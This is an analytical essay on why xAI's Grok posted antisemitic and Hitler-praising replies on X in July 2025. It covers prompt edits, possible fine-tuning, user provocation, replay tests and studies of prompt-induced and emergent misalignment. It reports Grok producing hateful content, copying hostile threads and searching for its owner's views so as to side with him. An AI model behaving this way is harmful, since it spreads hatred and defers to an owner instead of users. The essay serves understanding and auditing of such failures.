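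The company then retested the complete bot with simulations of the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies. This is a sensible way to check whether the known failures recur, but it can't find failures that only other threads would trigger. Its value therefore depends on how many other inputs xAI included, which the company did not report. xAI also added new steps before release and "observability systems", an engineering term for records that let staff see what software is doing while it runs. A log of the bot's complete input would have shown the old instructions from the first reply after the update, but xAI did not say what its new systems record.

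On 21 July, the members of Congress asked xAI for more detail by 11 August. They wanted to know which safety tests the company completes before it updates Grok, whether any of those tests cover antisemitism or violence against Jews, and whether there had been warning signs before release. They also asked whether xAI had followed a different process for the July update, but they dated that update to 4 July, the day of Musk's announcement, and did not mention the code update that xAI had blamed nine days before their letter.

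## Whether the instructions caused the July replies

In its account of 12 July, xAI wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase that NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes. The phrase could mean that nobody changed the model's weights on the night of the update. It could also mean that the weights played no part in the replies. That is a much stronger claim, and Musk contradicted it the same day. In a post that Maginative reproduces, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". (A foundation model is the general model that a company trains on a huge body of text before adapting it to its products.)

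Earlier that week, on 9 July, Musk had called Grok "too compliant to user prompts". According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*, he also blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate the bot. Within four days he had blamed the users, the prompt and the weights. These explanations could all be true, since new instructions may have strengthened the model's existing tendency to go along with users, who then pushed it further. But the 12 July post is limited evidence about the 8 July replies. Musk used it to promote xAI's next foundation model, and he had probably been editing the prompt of Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, after the replies.

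### Replies from before the update

The bot's claims about Jewish executives in Hollywood are the clearest problem for xAI's account, because they came before the update. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) dates them to 5 July, while The Forward dates them to Sunday, 6 July. MobileSyrup embeds an earlier reply from the same thread, also dated 6 July. Time zones could explain the difference, since 10 PM on Saturday in California is already Sunday in New York. Even a reply posted in the last minute of Sunday, Pacific time, would have come 23 hours before the update went live.

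The thread began with a vague post about films becoming almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". Someone asked Grok "once I know what?", and the bot answered with a list that included anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity. A user later asked whether a particular group was behind these themes. The original post may have been hinting at that theory, but no user had stated it before Grok gave its list.

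In June, according to eWeek, Grok had written that many factors shape media content and that claims of "Jewish control" are antisemitic. Something may have changed between then and the July replies, but the comparison is rough because the questions may have been worded differently.

The weekend replies were milder than Tuesday's. In them, the bot attributed its claims about Hollywood to "critics" and did not recommend rounding anyone up. The update could therefore have caused the escalation, even though it can't have caused the first antisemitic replies.

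But Tuesday's threads also differed from earlier ones. Once the first screenshots spread, users had a reason to try to provoke worse replies, and xAI gave "increased abusive usage" as its reason for disabling the bot. More provocation would have produced more bad replies even if the instructions had stayed the same.

The end of the episode doesn't show whether the instructions caused the July replies. If xAI had removed the old lines and left everything else running, a sudden return to normal replies would have been strong evidence that the lines were the cause. But xAI also switched the bot off and changed other code. On Wednesday morning The Forward asked Grok again about a twentieth-century historical figure, and Grok named Nelson Mandela, with Martin Luther King Jr. and Rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel as other contenders. The bot on X had stopped giving text answers the evening before, so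 this reply probably came from the private assistant. If so, the product, the thread and the instructions had all changed, and any of these changes could explain the better answer.

### The published edit of 6 July

The rewritten prompt is an obvious possible cause of the weekend replies, if the bot was using it before it appeared on GitHub. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X* argues that two of its lines, on biased media and politically incorrect claims, "likely contributed" to the antisemitic replies. Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people".

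Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the line about politically incorrect claims could have caused the July replies alone. He was very confident that adding it to the system prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that if one line in a prompt was all that had kept Grok in check, that was like "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He would expect a developer to prevent hateful replies through training, or at least with a separate model that detects hate speech.

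Both men judged Sunday's line before xAI disclosed the eleven others, so their doubts don't show that the whole set was too weak to cause the replies, especially since the restored lines told the bot to mirror the post and did not require evidence for politically incorrect remarks. Mowshowitz's comparison with other chatbots still suggests a test. If the same eleven lines left another company's model polite in the same threads, Grok's weights must have made a difference. xAI has not reported such a test.

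xAI apparently did not consider Sunday's line dangerous by itself, since Grok 4's prompt again allowed politically incorrect claims, as The Decoder reported.

The two sets of instructions may also have done more harm together than either would have alone. In May, Mark Riedl, the director of Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing, told 404 Media that language models can respond unpredictably to hidden instructions, "especially if they run contrary to other instructions". On 8 July, the input may have contained both Sunday's line and the older, looser one, which would conflict. KEYT reported that Riedl suspected the system prompt in July as well.

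### New training and old training data

Messing thought a change in training was a more likely cause than the prompt. Mowshowitz's default assumption was fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. About two weeks before the episode, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect" statements to train on, which could have supplied the examples. A small fine-tuning run can take days or less, so there was enough time for one. New weights would also explain why the bot's replies changed over the weekend, before the update.

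However, nobody outside xAI has produced direct evidence of such a run. Messing and Mowshowitz inferred it from Grok's behavior, partly because the published prompt seemed too weak to explain that behavior. Their inference became much weaker when xAI disclosed more instructions.

In a more specific version of the theory, the bot was already running on Grok 4. The journalist Max Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, attributes this version to Wyatt Walls, the X user who had noticed the removal of cautions from the prompt. Around the start of the episode, the bot answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. Walls thought this resembled Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions, and took it as a sign that xAI had put the new model on X before announcing it.

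A search result could also explain the Epstein reply. If the bot had retrieved a statement by Musk and repeated it without changing "I" to "he", it would have produced the same kind of text. Czopek reports that Grok 3 remained in place until 9 July. Walls's theory is possible, but one odd reply is not enough evidence to support it.

Other writers point to Grok's training data. The Intercept (2025) describes the episode as part of a continuing pattern of hateful AI output that results from training on social media. Beacken and Becker (2025), in *Chatbot Grok Doesn't Glitch*, argue that Grok repeated antisemitic ideas already circulating online, including on X. Something like this must be part of the explanation, because none of the appended lines mention Jews, surnames or Hitler. The "every damn time" meme must have come from the weights, the thread or a search.

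Training data can't explain the timing, though. A model that learned the meme months earlier could have repeated it in June too. Most large language models' training data probably includes plenty of antisemitic text, and developers use later training to make the models unlikely to repeat it. Himanshu Tyagi, a professor at the Indian Institute of Science who cofounded the AI company Sentient, warned in KEYT's report that loosening one restriction can change other behavior in ways that developers don't yet understand. His warning applies to editing a prompt as well as to retraining a model.

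### Search results and provocation by users

Search results may also have contributed. Over the weekend the bot told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited analyses from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Mowshowitz pointed out that a bot that relies on a few sources will repeat their claims. It might have answered differently if its search had returned analyses from a liberal think tank.

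A later problem with Grok 4 shows that search can also bring back the bot's own bad replies. Users who asked for the model's surname sometimes got "Hitler". According to xAI, whose explanation Willison (2025) discusses, the model had no surname, searched for one and found posts about the "MechaHitler" episode. This happened after 8 July and in a different model, so it doesn't show that retrieval caused the original replies. But by Tuesday afternoon X was full of screenshots and discussion of the bot's behavior. A search at that point could have given the bot this material, even when it was replying to a user who had never seen the first reply.

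Musk's remark about compliance shifts attention to the users who wrote the requests. Some were clearly trying to provoke the bot. A user who asks which historical figure would best "deal with" Jewish activists is hinting at an answer. Some may have used hidden text that doesn't appear in a screenshot. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), the largest published collection of Grok's replies, supports the idea that users can draw the bot into hostile language. It covers 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025. An automatic toxicity detector flagged 366 of the bot's replies, or 0.09%. Three people then read those replies and found that in most cases the user had either asked the bot to play a character or written in aggressive slang that the bot copied.

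A flagged reply from 17 March opens by calling the user a "dipshit" and then gives an accurate answer about a page on a military website, so Grok could be insulting months before the July update. The insult may have come from the model's weights, but xAI wasn't publishing its prompts in March, and the old prompt lines may still have been in regular use.

The collection provides little evidence about 8 July itself. The detector flagged no threats or attacks on identity, although the bot had posted both that day. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them. They had also roughly halved their sampling rate in July. The detector responds to obscene words, so it could easily miss a politely worded claim about who runs Hollywood.

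An extremist thread doesn't always lead to an extremist reply, either. In another thread from the collection, someone had posted a video of a Hitler speech, and a user asked Grok how a cartoon mermaid would handle "jewish subversion" in her kingdom. Whatever its instructions were at the time, Grok answered that she would be brave and kind, and that the phrase clashed with the show's spirit of friendship.

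Angus Johnston disputed the explanation that Grok was copying earlier posts. KnowTechie reports that he cited threads without provocation in which Grok introduced the hateful content itself. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* also mentions observers who saw antisemitic comments without clear prompting. If they are right, copying can't fully explain the replies.

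It isn't always clear whether a user provoked a reply. JNS describes antisemitic rhymes that the bot wrote in response to a photo of eight Jewish men. A photo contains no slur, but whoever posted it may have wanted that response. Counting the unprovoked replies would require reading the complete threads, including deleted posts.

### The private app as a comparison

xAI said the July fault was confined to the bot on X, and users reported that the private app behaved normally. This is some of the best evidence for xAI's explanation. If two products use the same weights and only one misbehaves, the difference must lie somewhere in what surrounds the model.

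The argument assumes that the bot and the app ran the same weights, but xAI has not said exactly which version each was running. If only the bot had received a fine-tuned model or an early copy of Grok 4, the comparison would look the same, but the app's normal behavior would be evidence about a different model.

Even with identical weights, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the eleven lines. The app has no public thread above the user's question, so it had no hostile posts to copy. Its ordinary instructions were also different, and its search results may have been too. To isolate the effect of the eleven lines, xAI would have to take the bot's complete input for a bad reply, delete only those lines and run it again. xAI may have done this in its ablations.

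User reports are also less informative than they seem. Anyone could see the bot's replies on X, while an offensive answer in the app stayed private unless the user shared it. Many people tried to provoke the public bot because it had an audience. A problem that appeared once in several thousand private chats could easily have gone unnoticed.

### A hypothetical experiment

An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the weights, the restored lines and the thread independently. The old weights would be the last version from before the suspected retraining, and the new weights would be those the bot used on 8 July. If xAI did not retrain the model, a different model could replace the old version. The tester would ask the same questions under every combination, keep the search results fixed and count the hateful replies. The numbers below are invented.

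| Weights | Restored lines | Hateful replies per 1,000, benign thread | Hateful replies per 1,000, extremist thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Absent | 0 | 2 |
| Old | Present | 1 | 20 |
| New | Absent | 1 | 10 |
| New | Present | 5 | 200 |

Suppose the bot on 8 July was in the worst condition, with new weights, the restored lines and an extremist thread. Deleting the lines would reduce the hateful replies from 200 to 10, so an engineer who ran this test could fairly report that the prompt had caused the problem. Going back to the old weights while keeping the lines would reduce the hateful replies to 20, so a critic could fairly blame the model. Replacing the thread with a harmless one would reduce them to 5, so Musk could fairly blame the users.

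These reductions add up to far more than 100%, so the blame can't be divided into a share for each factor. With the old weights, no restored lines and a benign thread as the baseline, each change alone adds at most 2 hateful replies per 1,000, while all three together add 200. Adding the lines triggers the failure, but their effect is this large only with the new weights and a thread that is not benign.

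The same numbers help assess Johnston's objection. Suppose the bot writes 100,000 replies, 99% of them in benign threads. With the new weights and the restored lines, it would post 495 hateful replies in the 99,000 benign cases and 200 in the 1,000 extremist ones. Most of its hateful replies would then come from threads without earlier bigotry, even though a reply in an extremist thread would be 40 times as likely to be hateful. Johnston could find plenty of unprovoked examples, and xAI could still be right that hostile threads made the bot much worse. But xAI would need something other than mirroring to explain those 495 replies, such as the line about offending people who are politically correct.

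Other results would favor simpler explanations. If the new weights produced 200 hateful replies in extremist threads with or without the lines, retraining would be the main cause and the 7 July update would hardly matter. If the old and new weights both went from about 2 to 200 when the tester added the lines, the suspected retraining would be irrelevant. Even then, the failure would still depend on how the model was trained, because a differently trained model might follow "Reflect that in your response" by copying a hateful post's informal tone but not its hatred.

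The public evidence, mainly xAI's own ablations and the escalation after the update, suggests that the restored lines played some role. The weekend replies suggest that the bot already had a problem without those lines. The evidence is weakest on whether the weights had recently changed, because it comes from Musk's announcements and guesses based on a few strange replies.

A real experiment would also have to vary Sunday's edit and the search results, because either could have contributed. With two versions of each, the eight combinations become 32. At 1,000 replies per combination, the experiment would need 32,000 replies, which Grok's developers could generate in less than a day. Outsiders can't run the experiment without the bot's weights, its complete instructions and the deleted threads.

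## The repairs of July 2025 and their measured effects

Outsiders could still run a smaller experiment, because xAI had saved several versions of its prompt on GitHub and the developer interface let anyone try them on a Grok model. The New York Times did this for an analysis published by early September 2025. Its test covers the week after 8 July, when xAI made several further edits to the prompt to repair the bot. xAI made these edits in response to posts about Hitler, but they changed answers about gender, government and the economy.

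### The edits from 8 to 15 July

In the first repair, on the night of 8 July, xAI deleted the line it had added on 6 July permitting politically incorrect claims. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of how users see system prompts, dates the deletion to 9 July, probably because of a difference in time zones.

xAI deleted the line only from the prompt of the bot on X. Grok 4, which xAI released the next day, had the same line in the prompt of its private assistant. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, noted this with surprise on 11 July. The assistant kept the permission for about three days after xAI had withdrawn it from the bot.

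On 11 July, xAI added instructions that, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, told Grok to be more independent and not to blindly trust the mainstream media and other secondary sources. The permission to make politically incorrect claims also returned, reworded as "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated". Neumann and colleagues date this line to 12 July, but if their dates run a day ahead here too, it may have been part of the same edit. The new wording allows such claims, while the old wording told the model not to shy away from them. Both versions had the same condition about evidence, so the new line was no stricter on that point, although some coverage had suggested it was.

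The prompt at the time also gave Grok "a fantastic sense of dry humor", allowed vulgarity and included the instruction to "never parrot the crap from context". The last instruction seems meant to fix the fault xAI had just described, in which the bot copied hostile threads, but it is vague. A bot that checks a post about a collapsed bridge has to use the context, and the instruction doesn't specify whether repeating a death toll from the thread counts as parroting. xAI deleted all three sentences on 15 July.

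Press accounts of that day's edit contradict each other. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI seemed to have removed the permission for political incorrectness along with the dry humor. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* says the updated prompt contained the permission, and The Decoder says xAI had restored an earlier prompt containing it. All three could be right if xAI deleted the newer wording and restored the 6 July wording. BusinessGhana quotes a passage from the updated prompt about "deep analysis" of current events that matches the 6 July prompt, which supports this explanation. The permission would then appear in both the deleted and the added lines, so someone who checked only the deletions would think it was gone.

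### Searches for Musk's opinions and for a surname

The edits of 15 July also dealt with two faults that users had found in Grok 4, one of which was its tendency to look up Musk's views. Willison reproduced this on his first attempt by asking which side Grok supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanding a one-word answer. The model's visible reasoning included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". Another user who asked the same question saw the model search for Grok's own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine".

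Whether Grok searched for Musk's views depended on the subject and the wording. The Decoder reports similar searches for questions about abortion and the First Amendment, but none for one about the best type of mango. When Willison changed "who do you" to "who should one", Grok ignored the one-word limit, ran five searches and wrote a long answer with a comparison table. In tests by the news agency AFP, carried by SpaceDaily, Grok mentioned Musk for certain questions but not for most. Asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok looked at polls and then at Musk's posts. It found no mention of the election there, but still wrote that Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision".

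Grok 4 had no known instruction to consult Musk's views. Willison got the model to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt began by identifying the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. Willison guessed that the model combined this with its knowledge that Musk owns xAI and concluded that Musk's views were relevant to its own. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company". If that is right, a harmless line about who made the model contributed to political behavior that a reviewer could hardly have predicted from reading it.

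The other fault was that Grok 4 gave its surname as "Hitler", which it had picked up from posts about the July episode. xAI addressed the two problems by adding lines to separate prompt files, which Willison (2025) copied. Under the first addition, responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of earlier Groks, Musk or xAI. The second stated that outside sources on Grok's "identity, behavior, or preferences" could not be trusted and that the model should avoid searching for them. xAI later added "even when asked" to this instruction. A copy of Grok 4's prompt in *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) has a further line requiring the model to reject outright any "inappropriate or vulgar" replies by Grok that turn up in its search results.

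The ban on searching probably has a drawback. If a user asks why Grok praised Hitler on 8 July, the question is about Grok's behavior, so the model should answer without searching. Because the event happened after its training data ended, the model may have no information about it and could wrongly deny that it happened. Before the repair, a search would have found the news reports.

xAI seems to have regarded the lines about Musk as temporary. On 13 July a developer's comment in the prompt said that taking preferences from Musk's public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and promised a fix to the model itself. The company's statement two days later gave no figures for how often either kind of search had occurred, or how often it still occurred with the new lines in place.

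### The replay test by The New York Times

The Times used 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. Its reporters sent them to Grok through the developer interface, together with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. They asked the questions repeatedly, according to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports thousands of responses in total.

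| Saved prompt | Main change | Result in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | First published version | Declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, for lack of "neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | Permission for politically incorrect claims | Said that the left had been "associated with more violent incidents" |
| 8 July | Permission deleted | Answers moved clearly to the left; the number of genders was "potentially infinite" |
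| 11 July | Distrust of secondary sources, more independence | More than half of the answers moved to the right; the idea of infinite genders was "subjective fluff" and there were only two |

The version tested in the 8 July row was probably the one xAI saved that night, after the deletion. The Decoder gives that date for the answer about infinite genders, and heise reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved the answers to the left. If xAI changed nothing else in the prompt at the time, comparing the tested version with the version of 6 July amounts to an ablation of a single line. The line was not specifically about gender, but the version without it gave an answer about gender that was far from the "politically incorrect" one Grok gave three days later.

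The shift by 11 July was uneven. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as finding that answers about government and the economy were especially likely to have moved right. About a third of the answers had moved left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Times took this as a sign that Musk's ability to alter Grok's behavior was limited. The gap between subjects also grew over time, according to heise. An instruction to distrust the media and think independently doesn't specify any conclusion about abortion, so the model may have relied on what it had learned in training.

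The count of questions is weaker evidence of a push to the right than it sounds. More than half of 41 is at least 21, and a third is about 14. If exactly 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, chance alone would produce at least that many rightward moves about 16% of the time, assuming each of the 35 was equally likely to move either way. The pattern by subject is better evidence, because random variation would not normally send economic answers one way and social answers the other. The size of each shift also matters, but neither The Decoder nor heise reports it, and neither explains how the reporters placed answers on a scale from left to right. A refusal to answer without "neutral statistics" is especially hard to score, because it is not obviously a centrist position.

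The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, which The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok". Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the political slant. The test can't show whether they also caused hateful replies, because none of the survey questions asked the model to join in with an antisemitic thread.

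The analysis also includes an exchange on X, which New England Public Media (2025) describes in a discussion with Times reporter Kate Conger. A user asked the bot to name the greatest threat to Western civilization. The bot answered "misinformation and disinformation", and Musk promised to "fix that by morning". The bot's next answer was "low fertility rates", a concern of Musk's. A prompt edit could have caused the change, but the bot searches X and sometimes looks for Musk's opinions there, so it could also have found his complaint and answered in line with his view without any edit.

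### What the saved prompts could not recreate

The question about political violence shows how far a replay can differ from the live bot. In June the live bot said right-wing violence was worse, and Musk complained about that answer. In the replay, which used the prompt of 16 May, the bot avoided a similar question. Unless xAI had changed the prompt between 16 May and the June answer, the difference must have come from something else, such as the wording of the question, the search results, the model or chance.

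Survey questions are also asked on their own, while most requests to the bot come from inside a thread. A model instructed to reflect the tone of a post has little tone to reflect in a neutral question about taxes. Search results are hard to recreate too. Even if the reporters had given the model a search tool, it would have returned results from the day of the test, including coverage of Grok's behavior.

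The most serious gap is for 8 July. The saved prompts lack the eleven lines that upstream code had added, so replaying the published version leaves out the text that xAI blamed. xAI also updated its public files by hand, so even the ordinary versions may not match what the bot was running on their listed dates.

Which model the Times tested is also uncertain. The bot apparently ran on Grok 3 until 9 July and on Grok 4 soon after. If the Times used one model throughout, the differences between its results come from the prompts and not from a change of model, which is an advantage. But some prompts would then have been tested on a model they were not used with on X, so the shifts may have been larger or smaller in the real bot.

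Changing the model can alter political answers even without a prompt edit. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July, using the same conversations about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first question and to the first follow-up that pressed it for one. Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives, and its positions differed as well. The study could not establish whether xAI intended the changes or they were a side effect of training.

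### The permission for politically incorrect claims returns

By 15 July the bot's prompt again allowed politically incorrect claims, and the prompt for Grok 4's private assistant had never stopped allowing them. The Decoder's account of the Times analysis lists Grok's blunders and the fixes that followed, and it includes no second outbreak like that of 8 July after the permission returned. That absence supports Zvi Mowshowitz's doubt that such a line alone could have caused the July replies.

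The effect of an instruction on the rate of hateful replies is the rate with the instruction minus the rate without it, given the same model weights and other instructions. Since a rate can't be negative, the effect can't be larger than the rate with the instruction. If the bot posted very few hateful replies after 15 July with the permission in place, the permission was adding very few at that time. So either it had also added few on 8 July, or it had added more then because the model or the other instructions were different.

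The bot had moved to a new model, and the eleven restored lines were gone, including the one that let it offend people without requiring evidence. xAI had reorganized the code around the bot and added the instruction about independent analysis. Grok 4's assistant also had an instruction to give a "non-partisan viewpoint" on political questions worded to force a particular answer. All this changed within about a week, so it is impossible to tell from the public record which difference mattered most.

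Grok's political answers also suggest that the surrounding text matters. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that edits after the rightward shift of July brought Grok closer to neutral again. If this refers to the edit of 15 July, the answers moved toward the center under a prompt that permitted politically incorrect claims. The version of 11 July may have contained a milder form of that permission, in which case two prompts that both allowed such claims produced noticeably different politics. If it did not, the answers became less right-wing when xAI restored the permission. Either way, judging by the permission alone would have given the wrong idea of where Grok's answers were heading.

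## Why a few lines can change answers on unrelated subjects

The New York Times reran Grok's saved system prompts and found that deleting one line about politically incorrect claims moved the answers to a broad set of survey questions to the left, although the line mentioned none of their subjects. This is possible because a language model calculates every reply from its whole input, which always includes the system prompt, rather than from separate instructions for each subject.

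With fixed weights, a reply *y* is a sample from *p*(*y* | *s*, *c*, *x*), where *s* is the system prompt, *c* is the context (mainly the thread and search results) and *x* is the user's request. The model generates the reply piece by piece, so the probability of the whole reply is a product:

*p*(*y* | *s*, *c*, *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *s*, *c*, *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *s*, *c*, *x*, *y*₁) × …

The system prompt *s* appears in every factor, so replacing it with an edited version *s*′ can change every word choice in every reply, whether the user asks about elections or kittens.

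Small changes in the probability of each word also add up over a whole reply. If an edit raises the chance of a slur from 0.01% to 0.1% at each word, the chance of at least one slur in a 100-word reply rises from about 1% to almost 10%.

The formula does not tie an edit's reach to its length. Deleting "not" from "do not insult users" could affect every conversation, while adding two pages about subscription refunds might barely change a reply about baseball. The reply would probably still change slightly, since even typing errors in a system prompt can cause detectable shifts in a model's answers, as Kröger and Barkett note. How large the shifts are and which answers they affect depends on what the model learned in training.

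### Instructions without a condition

Many instructions, such as Grok's line about extreme skepticism toward mainstream authority, are written without any limit on subject, and the model receives them with every question. An employee given that line would probably assume it was meant for rumors and politicians' promises. A model might also interpret the line that narrowly, but only if its training led it to.

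The edit of 14 May fits this pattern best, if it required Grok to take a position on "white genocide" without limiting when to express it. xAI never published the text, so this is conjecture.

Kröger and Barkett tested a related case with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They took short neutral prompts and added a belief in one conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Trump's 2016 campaign. They also told the model to let this outlook influence its answers without mentioning it. Then they asked general political questions that didn't mention the theories. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and checked whether answers from the two prompts differed more than they would if shuffled randomly between the two groups. The method detected a change in all 62 cases for each OpenAI model and in 61 of 62 for Claude. When the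 prompt stayed the same, it raised at most one false alarm in 38 comparisons per model.

A belief about one alleged plot therefore affected answers to general political questions. But the prompts included instructions to let that belief influence the answers. Typing errors can also affect the method's results, so those results don't show that the answers became more conspiratorial.

A constant emphasis in the prompt can also change a model's judgments without changing its test score. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in three small models. In one experiment, they kept the claims and evidence fixed and varied whether the prompt stressed support or refutation. Across their experiments, they report measurable changes in the models' judgments and choice of evidence.

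For example, suppose a model checks 100 claims and gets 80 right. After an edit that stresses skepticism, it also rejects 20 claims it used to accept, ten of them false and ten true. It still gets 80 right, so a developer who tracks only the score would see no difference.

### A change in which instruction prevails

A deployed model follows many instructions in its prompt and also has habits from training, such as refusing to praise Hitler. When instructions in a prompt conflict, the model may favor one or produce a muddled reply that tries to satisfy both, according to *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025). A new line can change which instruction or habit prevails without mentioning the others. For example, if an operator adds "match the tone of the post" to the prompt of a bot that avoids slurs, the new line conflicts with avoiding slurs only in threads that contain them,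 and whether the bot uses slurs there depends on which has more influence.

The lines that upstream code restored on 7 July are the best-supported match, because xAI concluded from its ablations that the instruction on tone and context had taken priority over answering responsibly or refusing. The restored lines may also have overridden the demand for evidence in the 6 July prompt, but this is conjecture.

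Research on examples in prompts shows how much such an instruction can matter. Afonin and colleagues reported that a few examples of narrow bad behavior in a prompt can make a model's answers harmful on other subjects, with no change to its weights. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated when this happens. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless financial advice and then asked it general questions, many unrelated to money. Another model scored each answer, and coherent answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values counted as misaligned. In some runs, the prompt also included an instruction to continue the style and attitude of the examples.

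| How the eight examples appeared | Misaligned answers without the request to continue | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| As a log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% | 52.3% |
| As documents | 0% | 68.0% |

When Liu and colleagues replaced the bad examples with sensible advice of the same length, the request to continue produced no misaligned answers. The misaligned answers required both the bad examples and a reason to imitate them.

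That reason can be implicit. When the examples appeared as questions and answers, followed by a new question and a blank for its answer, the model gave misaligned answers 30.0 percentage points more often than when the same advice appeared as documents. For advice about extreme sports, the gap was 31.6 points. One test question came from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the question-and-answer examples, the model recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt, whereas after the documents it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

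Grok 4.1 was less susceptible. The question-and-answer format raised its rate of misaligned answers by 10.9 points for finance. With a request to continue, it gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when the financial advice appeared as its own earlier replies, but less than 2% of the time when the advice came from a tool. xAI released this model after July 2025, and the posts in an X thread are mostly other people's, so the figures don't directly apply to the bot's behavior on 8 July. But they suggest that a bot's own bad replies further up a thread could influence it more than the same words in a search result.

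A short instruction can also prevent the effect. Liu and colleagues put the bad examples and a request to imitate them in the user's message, and got misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. A system prompt that labeled the material as untrusted evidence reduced this to 0 of 105 answers in each of four conditions. Removing such a caution, as xAI reportedly did on 6 July, can therefore matter as much as adding a bad line, although nobody has tested the lines that xAI removed.

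### From a tone to a character

In the text a model learns from, certain ways of speaking tend to appear with certain opinions. For example, people who pride themselves on being politically incorrect often hold similar views about gender, immigration and the press. When an operator requests only their tone in a prompt, the input becomes more like something they would write or read, so the model's likely replies include their opinions as well as their jokes.

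The permission for politically incorrect claims may have worked by suggesting a conservative character to the model. That would fit the leftward shift in Grok's answers after the phrase was deleted, but it is still conjecture. The model could instead have applied the permission to every question as an ordinary instruction.

Measurements inside models show that asking a model to play a character has unusually large effects. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked 17 models 100 questions, each with 20 different system prompts and with none. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and they scored the similarity of each layer's activity with and without the prompt from 0 to 1. They counted a layer as altered if its score fell below 0.95. With identical prompts, the average score was 0.997.

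| Type of system prompt | Average share of layers altered, 14 smaller models |
|---|---|
| Persona | 50.3% |
| Output format | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal | 4.9% |

The order seems to depend on how far the requested style is from the model's usual one. The Shakespearean actor prompt altered 61.2% of the layers, while the kindergarten teacher prompt altered 36.2%. Length does not explain the order, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average than the persona prompts. The high figure for formatting is a reason for reviewers not to treat layout instructions as cosmetic.

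These figures measure the size of an internal change but not its direction. "You have no restrictions" altered almost the same layers as the safety prompts, although it is meant to produce the opposite behavior. Usama and Chang also cite research in which a single direction in a model's internal activity controlled whether the model refused a request, so a small internal change can have serious consequences. But a Shakespearean reply about taxes may contain the same advice as a plain one, even if the internal activity differs in half the layers.

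Grok sometimes changes its tone without changing the substance of its answer. In a thread collected by Migliarini and colleagues, a user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, then swore at the bot. Grok replied with street slang and profanity, but it still explained the movement as an effect of heat on muscle proteins.

At other times Grok seems to infer a set of opinions from a single clue. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* added a question about gun control to conversations about abortion. Grok was the only system tested whose answers mirrored the side the user had taken on abortion. This clue came from the user rather than the system prompt, but the result shows that a clue about one political subject can affect Grok's answers on another.

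### How fine-tuning differs from a prompt edit

Narrow training can also cause broad changes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines the term as an increase in misaligned behavior that is caused by fine-tuning, appears outside the subject of the training data, and isn't explained by a loss of ability. This definition excludes the effect of examples in a prompt, which Liu and colleagues also call emergent misalignment.

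For an operator, the main difference is how to undo the damage. Deleting a harmful instruction removes it from the next input, though bad replies may remain in the thread. A model trained on insecure code has already learned from it, so deleting the code afterward doesn't change the model.

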